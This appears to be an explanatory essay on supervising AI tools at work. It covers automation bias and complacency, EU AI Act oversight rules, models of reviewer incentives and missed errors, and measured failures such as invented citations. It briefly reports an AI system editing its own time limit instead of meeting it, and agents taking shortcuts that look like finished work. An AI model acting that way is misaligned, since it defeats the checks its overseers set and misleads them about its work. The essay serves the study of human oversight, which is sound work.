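# Supervising AI tools at work: knowing how they fail and catching their errors

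## What it means to supervise an AI tool

Supervising an AI tool means directing a system that does a piece of work, checking what comes back and answering for the result. The supervisor may have any job title, such as programmer, doctor, editor or paralegal. People in these jobs used to spend most of the day producing work, and many now spend a growing part of it judging a machine's work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of programmers who hand tasks to AI coding agents, describes their case as part of a wider shift across design, writing and other office work toward defining goals, evaluating outcomes and stepping in when necessary.

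An analyst at a freight company, for example, writes a monthly report on fuel costs. Until recently she pulled the figures from the company's database, worked out in a spreadsheet why some routes had become more expensive, and wrote ten pages for the finance director. She knew the figures well because she had handled each of them. Now she writes a page of instructions for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, files or a code runner. Twenty minutes later she has a ten-page draft with charts. Her name still goes on the report, and the director will still ask her where a number came from.

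Her work now has six parts. She specifies the task, including which routes and months to cover and what counts as a fuel cost. She delegates it, which includes deciding what data the agent may open and which parts she keeps for herself. She may monitor the agent while it runs. She then checks the draft, corrects it or sends it back, and answers for the version that goes out. Any of these steps can go wrong. If her instructions leave out fuel surcharges, the agent may return a tidy report on the wrong quantity, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

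People did this kind of work before AI agents existed. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) described it in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft and ships, the remote control of undersea robots and the monitoring of hospital patients. The operator has to take in a lot of information quickly and reason from it, and a wrong decision can have serious consequences. Researchers in that tradition divide supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The analyst's six parts leave out learning, which matters because a supervisor who has learned how a tool fails knows where to look next time.

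Programmers do much of their supervision before the agent starts the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, describes four forms of oversight: developers set limits and provide background information in advance, draft a plan with the agent, watch it run and stop it if necessary, and review and fix the output afterwards. These categories are based only on programmers, who can often run a program to see if it works, while analysts and lawyers have fewer such tests.

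### Language models and agents

Most of these tools rely on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building a paragraph token by token. Developers train the model by adjusting the function's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. They then adjust the numbers further to favour answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly. The basic procedure has no separate step that checks a sentence against the facts, so the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*,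 point out that models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, which makes the errors hard to detect.

An agent runs a model in a loop. The model's output may contain a command, such as a database query. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. Tools let an agent make checks that a model alone cannot, such as running the code it has written and reading the error message. They also let it take actions that a supervisor may be unable to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Because each step builds on the text of earlier ones, if the agent misreads a column at step 3, every chart it makes at step 30 may be wrong.

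### Three arrangements of supervision

The simplest way to supervise an agent is to check its output after it finishes. The analyst can take her time and read the whole draft, but she may know little about how the agent produced it. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described working this way. The participant would give the agent a prompt, turn to something else, and come back only to inspect what it had built.

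In another arrangement, the agent pauses before each important action, such as changing a file or spending money, and waits for the supervisor to approve or reject it. This lets the supervisor stop a mistake before it does harm. However, each request shows only a small part of the task, and most requests are routine. After many of them, a person may start approving requests without reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

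The supervisor may also watch a system that runs continuously, such as software that sorts incoming payments all day or steers a vehicle. The person has to notice problems unprompted, because there is no finished product to read and there may be no request to answer. They often have to act at once. This arrangement is closest to the control rooms that Sheridan and his co-authors had in mind.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's autonomy can be graded by how well it performs tasks, by the role it plays towards the user, or by the role it leaves to the user. The user's role is the most relevant to supervision, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses it to define five levels. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent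 only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. An observer can only monitor it. The approver's role corresponds to approving steps, and the observer's to watching a running system. Checking a finished output fits no single level, since an operator, a collaborator and a consultant may all end up with a product to judge.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. But how well a control works depends on the person operating it, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. The same person may also change how they supervise an agent within an hour, approving its first few commands one by one and then letting it run to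 the end.

### Mental models and reliance

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict what it will do and where it will go wrong. The analyst may be right to believe that her agent copies figures from the database accurately, but wrong to believe that it always detects when a month of data is missing. She will then overlook the gap. A failure mode is a recognisable, recurring way in which a system goes wrong, such as citing articles that do not exist. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* revised their mental model after encountering this failure mode, recalling that one such citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify more.

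Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or delegating tasks the system cannot do well. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole, despite having the expertise to act differently. Underreliance means rejecting or redoing output that was right, perhaps because an earlier error still bothers the person. Both terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, so people can rely on output they distrust. An analyst with ten minutes to her deadline may distrust a draft and send it anyway, which is overreliance if the draft is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, case by case.

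| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects or redoes |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Because supervision means judging a tool's output case by case, a sound experiment has to count both the wrong outputs people accept and the correct ones they reject. Suppose a tool is right in nine cases out of ten. A supervisor who accepts everything will also be right in nine cases out of ten without catching any errors, while one who rejects everything will catch every error but throw away all the good work. Neither a high rate of correct final answers nor a high rate of caught errors is therefore enough by itself to show that somebody supervises well. Long outputs are harder to count because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of judgement. A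 ten-page report with one wrong figure, for example, does not fit neatly into any cell of the table.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures call for, usually after it has performed well for a while. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." That remark doesn't necessarily describe complacency. Participants in the study adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and some deliberately left low-priority work unevaluated. Checking less is sensible when errors are rare and do little harm, so judging whether someone is complacent requires knowing how often the system fails and how much harm its failures do.

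Automation bias means giving a machine's suggestion more weight than the other evidence warrants. Complacency means checking the machine's work too little. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that they overlap, though they show up in different ways, and that attention is central to both. It also found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

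A laboratory task shows the two kinds of error that result. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes a simulated flight in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

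- An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the simulation, a gauge moved into its red zone, the aid gave no message, and the student did not respond.
- A commission error means following a wrong suggestion although evidence against it was available. Here the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the student carried it out.

Both errors differ from ordinary ignorance because the evidence that would have prevented them was on the screen. Researchers therefore look to attention and judgement, as well as skill, to explain them.

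### What the law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act writes some of this vocabulary into law. The relevant provision applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring and lending, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated at 27 July 2026. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The person in charge of oversight must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

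- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, so as to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

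For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 is largely about system design. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. Authority matters as much as knowledge, because a clerk who spots a wrong output cannot protect anyone without the power to overrule it. Neither article specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch.

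These duties do not apply yet. High-risk obligations were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legislators separated it from a larger package and hurried it through to beat the August date, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. An agent that drafts an internal report on fuel costs would ordinarily fall under neither annex, so the analyst's employer decides for itself how well she should understand the tool.

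### What the evidence has to settle

Article 14 rests on the assumption that people who understand a system's limits and keep automation bias in mind will oversee it better. This is plausible but may be wrong. According to the 2010 review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If this holds generally, requiring people to be aware of the bias would achieve little. But the review predates today's language models. Knowing where a particular tool goes wrong is also different from being warned to be careful about one's own bias, because it gives the analyst something specific to check for, such as missing months.

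The evidence has to show what share of errors supervisors miss. It also has to show whether supervisors who know how a tool fails catch more errors, or just reject more work, good and bad alike. Working conditions may matter more than this knowledge. A supervisor may do better with more time, fewer items to check, a second reader, or a tool that shows the source of each figure beside it.

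## Why checking work is a different task from doing it

A person who does a job well may still be bad at checking a machine's work. Doing the job keeps people in practice and familiar with the material. Checking helps less with both, and it requires them to stay attentive to output that is mostly right. Engineers and psychologists worked out most of the reasons for this by studying control rooms and cockpits, decades before language models existed. Economists have recently added another, about pay.

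### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the classic version of the argument, using chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of hard cases, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

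Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job requires more than average skill. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The freight analyst is in the same position as those former manual operators, and her successor may never have built the fuel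 report by hand.

Monitoring an automatic system takes training, even if it looks like the easy part of the job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look at or what to look for. Bainbridge also wrote that a company gives operators "an impossible task" when it installs an automatic system because the system does the job better than they do, and then asks them to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't verify each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. That judgement is a poor standard if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

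Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to control in real time. The analyst has an afternoon and a database, so she can confirm a fuel price without being better at arithmetic than the agent. She is closer to Bainbridge's operator when the agent explains why costs rose on a route using forty variables she has never looked at together. She can say that the explanation sounds reasonable, but a wrong one would sound reasonable too.

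Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She reasoned from other people's studies and from cases she knew, and did not measure how much any group of operators' skills had declined. Later studies have measured skill loss in people who work with AI.

### Context that comes from doing the work

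An operator also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and half-made decisions that raw readings alone would not have given them. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has none of these and has to act on very little information.

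Researchers now call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts of a situation and understanding what they mean. The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when automation turns an active participant into an onlooker, who then has poor situation awareness and performs worse when the system needs help.

The same thing happens with finished documents. If the analyst had compiled the figures herself, she would have noticed that one haulier's March invoices were late, put in an estimate, and made a note to replace it. The agent's draft shows the missing invoices as a fall in costs and fluently attributes the fall to better route planning. Nothing on the page looks wrong. She could have caught the error if she had known the invoices were late, which she would once have learned simply by compiling the figures.

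In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) trace the problem to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. The user supplies a goal, the agent turns it into a plan and then carries out the plan, and errors can enter at either step. The user has therefore delegated some of the judgement about how to do the job as well as the labour. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or worked from misaligned data or a flawed reference.

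Passi and Singh also describe an episode at Sakana AI, which introduced a system called The AI Scientist in 2024 to automate research. The company had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who read only the results would have had no reason to suspect this.

In their account, effective oversight requires a supervisor to know what the system can and cannot do, see its actions, have control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Being able to pause the system is of little use to someone who can't tell when to do it. Their examples, however, come from a team whose job was to find fault with agents, so they show where errors can go unnoticed but not how often an ordinary supervisor would miss them.

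The analyst could, in principle, recover the lost context by reading the agent's log of every step. But the log may be longer than the report, and it includes searches, commands and abandoned plans she didn't need to know about. Asking the system about its work is easier but less reliable. Hallsworth points out in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that a chatbot questioned about its confidence will produce something that reads like careful self-examination. A supervisor may then relax, as if a colleague had already checked the work.

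### Looking for something rare

Even a supervisor who knew the job fully would struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She therefore thought people could not do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

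Her half-hour limit fits a person who watches a payment system all day better than it fits the analyst, who reads a draft and can take a break. The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is more relevant to the analyst. Psychologists know it from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. Because the effect depends on how often targets appear, even a well-rested reviewer can show it.

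In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that must review large amounts of AI-assisted text, Naito (2026) expects the same pattern in people who review AI output, with reviewers checking less as errors become rare and missing a disproportionate share of those that remain. The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect in luggage screening can't be applied to reports, because a screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, while a wrong figure for fuel costs looks like any other figure.

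### How many errors get through

If reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, a more accurate tool helps less than its lower error rate suggests. Naito calculates the number of errors that escape review as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the error rate and d is the share of errors the supervisor detects. All the figures in the table below are invented.

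| Situation | Outputs | Error rate | Share missed | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tool, alert supervisor | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Better tool, less alert supervisor | 1,000 | 2% | 70% | 6 | 14 |
| Early tool's volume tripled and error rate halved, supervisor as alert as before | 3,000 | 5% | 20% | 120 | 30 |
| The same, supervisor now hurried | 3,000 | 5% | 40% | 90 | 60 |

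In the second row, the tool makes a fifth as many errors as in the first, but the number that escape falls only from 20 to 14. A manager who counts the errors reviewers catch would see a drop from 80 to 6 and conclude that the problem had almost gone. In the third row, the tool is twice as accurate and the supervisor is no worse, yet 50% more errors escape because volume has grown faster than accuracy.

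With 1,000 outputs and a 2% error rate, there are only 20 errors, so a supervisor who caught none of them would let through no more than escaped from the early tool. At a constant volume, falling alertness can offset only so much of the gain from a better tool, because a supervisor can't miss more errors than the tool makes. But if volume rises, the number of missed errors can keep rising with it.

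Higher volume also tends to make each check worse. Naito says real review requires V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. A team with 100 hours can give 1,000 outputs six minutes each. If the same team receives 3,000 outputs, it must either cut each review to two minutes or leave most outputs unreviewed.

Some evidence for this comes from patent offices. Naito cites research showing that when promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. The volume of applications can also jump quickly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito's own model is uncalibrated, though, and it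 covers institutions where anybody can submit as much as they like, whereas the freight company decides how many reports it wants.

A reviewer may fail because too little happens to hold their attention or because they have too much to review. Hallsworth notes that these two problems call for nearly opposite remedies. A bored reviewer needs more involvement in the work, while an overloaded one needs less to review.

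### When checking costs more than doing

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the analyst needs eight hours to write the report by hand. With the agent, she spends half an hour on instructions and three hours on checking. One draft in four is so poor that she writes the report herself, which adds two hours on average. Her average total is five and a half hours, so the agent saves time. But if the director wants every figure traced to an invoice, checking might take six hours, which raises the average to eight and a half. She would then be quicker without the agent, even though it writes a draft in twenty minutes.

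How long a check takes depends on the kind of error it is meant to find. Comparing a printed figure with the database takes seconds. But to check whether the agent omitted a route, the person checking has to redo part of the job by working out which routes belong in the report. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

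People under pressure can spend less time on checking by checking less thoroughly. The tool then seems to save several hours a month, because someone records the hours but not the extra errors. Comparing hours is only fair if the checked draft is as accurate as the report made without the tool.

### When it makes sense not to look

Checking takes time and attention, so a sensible supervisor will leave some work unchecked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, researchers on human-machine systems, made this point in 2000 when they objected to how their colleagues diagnosed complacency. An operator with several instruments to watch has to divide attention among them, and may reasonably look at a reliable one only now and then. That operator will miss some failures that happen between looks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often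 a good operator would have looked and show that this one looked less often.

Suppose a check costs $5 of the supervisor's time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that escapes costs $100. If the tool errs 10% of the time, a check prevents $8 of harm on average (0.10 × 0.80 × $100), so it is worth making. If the tool errs 2% of the time, a check prevents only $1.60 and isn't worth making. But if each error costs $1,000, the same check prevents $16 and is worthwhile again, which is why skipping checks may be sensible for an internal memo but negligent for a drug dose.

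*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate such a standard. Participants in a flight simulation had several tasks at once, one of them automated. The best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that simulation reliability alone was no reason to look less often. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model recommended, but their monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. The result supports Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard, but it also shows that people may not be justified by that standard in looking less at a reliable machine.

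Later laboratory work has measured complacency in ways that try to answer the objection. In an office, the calculation is difficult because it needs an error rate, which the supervisor learns by checking. If the tool starts to fail more often after an update, a supervisor who checks one draft in fifty will be slow to find out.

### Paying someone to stay alert

In the sums above, the person who checks the work also bears the harm from mistakes. Usually, though, the supervisor makes the effort while most of the harm falls on the employer or a customer. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School built an economic argument on this difference and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. When a tool is nearly always right, a worker can pass its output along unread and will nearly always look good. As the tool becomes more reliable, the employer must therefore pay more to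 make careful checking worth the worker's while. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* suggests that a rational company might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, letting it run without review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system to keep people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a tool errs with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The employer can see whether the final output is correct, but not the worker's effort. The output is correct with probability 1 − p + p·q(e).

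Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay by R·p·q′(e) and raises the cost of effort by c′(e), where the dash means the rate of change. The worker stops at the effort where the two are equal:

R = c′(e) / (p · q′(e))

Because p is in the denominator, the payment needed for a given level of effort grows as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues illustrate a related result with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, under which the worker's effort equals R × p. To have half of the errors caught, the employer must pay 5 units per correct output if the tool errs 10% of the time, and 50 units if it errs 1% of the time. The effort costs the worker one eighth of a unit in both cases.

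Yin and colleagues then prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final output, the required payment grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. This holds even if the rule uses spot checks or compares workers with one another. For more complicated rules, however, the proof guarantees only slow growth. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the lower bound on the payment rises with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. When errors fall from 10% to 1%, that bound doubles, while the cost of simply paying per correct output rises tenfold.

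These results are theorems about an imagined worker who cares only about money and effort and whose pay cannot fall below zero. A doctor who fears harming a patient, or an analyst whose name is on the report, has another reason to read carefully. Wharton advises on its page that professional norms are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. But Yin and colleagues assume in their model that workers have no such norms, so supporting that advice would require measurements of real supervisors.

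Yin and colleagues also propose a solution in which the employer deliberately inserts wrong outputs into a small share of tasks and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. With the same simple forms, errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10 units produce the same effort as before, at an average cost of a quarter of a unit per task, however accurate the tool is. Workers must be unable to tell the planted errors from real ones. Bainbridge had warned against a similar remedy for boredom, because operators who see a computer fail more often will stop trusting it.

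### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine many of these arguments and apply them to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing an agent takes expertise in the task, critical judgement and an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing. These abilities weaken as people work through agents, they say, because people then have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or build up knowledge. This leaves supervisors least prepared for the rare and unfamiliar failures where they are most needed.

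Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well, and developers count that approval as success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This could create a feedback loop, because supervisors are less likely to review such summaries carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so their support comes from other people's studies. They cite research that links sustained AI use to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. As initial evidence, they also cite an experiment that recorded brain activity and found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays. They cite Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that experienced developers use shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, such as assuming that code is correct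 once it passes its tests. They also rely on developers' published complaints that the work has become dull and distancing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and they describe it as potential.

The slogan is stronger than this evidence supports. The essay writers were producing text with an AI tool rather than checking its output, and their brain connectivity doesn't show how many errors they would catch. The developers' shortcuts show how they check now, but without a record of how well the same people checked a year earlier, we can't tell whether their checking has declined or they always took those shortcuts.

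The word "degrades" also covers conditions that last for very different times. A supervisor who is tired at four o'clock recovers overnight, and one who lacks context can regain it by reading the file. Only a lasting loss of skill or judgement changes the person. The theory and the developers' accounts make lost context and hasty approval quite credible. Lasting damage to the ability to oversee is also plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that do not establish it directly. They also give little weight to the possibility that experience improves oversight. Someone who has supervised a tool for a year has seen it fail many times and may know better than a newcomer where to look.

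To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in an agent's work when people first start supervising it and again some months later, and compare the supervisors with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand. If the share of errors the supervisors caught fell and stayed lower after a rest, that would support the strong version of the claim.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents demand more of users, who must authorise actions within a plan that is already running, whereas a search engine returns a page for them to judge. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This second answer is reasonable, since a supervisor's understanding of last year's system may be wrong about this year's. But it concerns outdated knowledge, which is a different problem from a decline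 in the supervisor's abilities.

### Better systems and automatic checks

Much of this would matter less if AI systems made very few errors, or if other software caught them. The escaped-error arithmetic partly supports this objection, since at a constant volume a sufficiently accurate tool lets through fewer errors than its predecessor did, even if nobody checks its work. If the remaining errors do little harm, as may be the case in an internal report, closely reviewing every page wastes the analyst's time.

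Naito replies that in fields such as patents and court filings, the absolute number of serious failures is what counts, and that number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The arithmetic is correct, but how much it matters depends on whether volume grows that fast, which is more likely at a patent office open to everyone than inside one company.

Bainbridge wrote that because people cannot watch for unlikely faults, an alarm system has to do it. She then asked who would notice when the alarm system failed. For the fuel report, a short program could confirm that every month is present and that the routes add up to the company total, and it would check the hundredth report as thoroughly as the first. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automating checks that require no judgement, but they say that better tools cannot make up for a supervisor who lacks the expertise or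 has been approving requests for too many hours.

Using one AI system to check another is more contentious. Naito objects that a system which is only probably right needs checking itself. The objection matters where a named person must answer for the result, but it is too strong as an argument about how many errors escape, because human reviewers are also only probably right. The better tool in the table makes 20 errors. If a second system catches 60% of them, eight remain. A person who misses 70% of those lets about six through, compared with 14 without the second system. Even if the eight are harder to spot and the person misses 90% of them, only about seven escape.

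These figures assume that the second system can detect the first one's errors. If both use the same database with the same missing invoices, the second may approve every figure. In the last case, human review also finds fewer than one error per thousand outputs, and whether that justifies the reviewer's salary depends on what the error would have cost. Better systems are therefore a good argument against asking people to read everything closely, but someone still has to decide which outputs the software can safely approve.

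### Where the errors fall

Two tools with the same error rate can be very different to supervise. Suppose each makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. The first tool's errors are scattered at random, while the second's are all in the 100 outputs that involve a currency conversion. A supervisor who knows this can spend her 100 hours on those outputs, giving each an hour instead of six minutes. One in five of them is wrong, so errors are no longer rare in what she reads. If she misses 20% of the errors, she overlooks four, compared with 14 if she checks all 1,000 outputs and misses 70%.

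A system's error boundary is the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Wharton's page advises managers that an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is easier to oversee than one that is uniformly reliable.

The advantage depends on the supervisor being right about the boundary. If she believes that all the errors are in currency conversions but half of them are elsewhere, she misses ten in outputs she never opens and two more in those she checks. That total of 12 is hardly better than before, and she may feel much safer. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines in economic terms how workers' false beliefs about an AI system's ability change their effort, and whether a more capable system then produces better joint results. A supervisor can learn a boundary only if the system's errors follow a pattern, and she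 can rely on it only while that pattern holds.

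## How current AI systems fail

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that AI systems' errors follow patterns, so a supervisor can learn where to look. But the patterns are messy, and one model can be the most reliable of its group on one task and the least reliable on a similar one. Some failures also can't be seen in the finished work. Researchers have measured some failures far better than others. They have counted thousands of invented references but have few figures for facts that a report leaves out.

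### Invented sources and unsupported claims

A model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that nothing supports. Invented references are the best-studied case, because anyone can check whether an article exists. A model that generates likely text can easily generate a likely title, author list and year. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references that give wrong details, such as the authors or the year, for real papers. Both kinds can look ordinary. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which the invented references always named real journals but gave titles of articles that did not exist.

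That study found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Not every later model does better. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same prompts and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models offered far fewer references than the others, so GPT-5-mini's low rate may come partly from leaving out doubtful ones.

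Many invented references get past authors and reviewers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They compared the share of references they could not match to any known work before language models came into wide use with the share afterwards, and attributed the increase to AI. They estimate that papers added to four large collections in 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Most affected papers contain only a few, so finding that some of a paper's references are sound doesn't show that the rest are. When the researchers traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained. Specialists in language technology also miss them. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers from that field's main conferences of 2024 and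 2025 that each contained at least one.

Looking up each source catches invented ones but misses a more common failure, in which the source is real but does not support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *HalluHard*. They gave a range of models 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, asked two follow-up questions after each, and told the models to cite their sources. In every field except programming, an automated judge then opened the cited source and looked for the claim. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 30.2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode failed in 38.2%. Without search, they failed in 60.0% and 53.8% of cases, respectively.

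On the research questions, 7.0% of the claims by Opus 4.5 with search had a faulty reference, and 29.5% had content that the source did not support. So at least 22 claims in every hundred cited a real source that did not support them. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because titles appear in many places online, whereas a paper's details appear only in its full text, which the models often could not open. The researchers chose hard questions, and half of the research questions were about little-cited papers, so error rates in ordinary office work should be much lower. The automated judge also disagreed with human readers on about one decision in eight. For her report, the analyst still has to open each source and find the sentence or figure, because a working link is little evidence that the source supports the claim.

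Programmers meet the same failure when a model recommends a software package, a ready-made piece of code, that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the lowest rate had barely changed in two years.

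### Wrong answers that read like right ones

If the analyst asks for the diesel tax in a neighbouring country and the model has no reliable information about it, the model can decline to answer or guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess. Its measure is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. In the October 2026 edition, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%.

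Answering correctly and declining to answer when unsure are separate abilities, and the difference matters to whoever checks the answers. In an invented comparison, model A answers 68 of 100 questions correctly, gets 16 wrong and leaves 16 unanswered, while model B answers 50 correctly, gets two wrong and leaves 48 unanswered. Model A gives more correct answers, but nearly one in five of the answers it gives is wrong, and a checker can't tell which ones from the wording.

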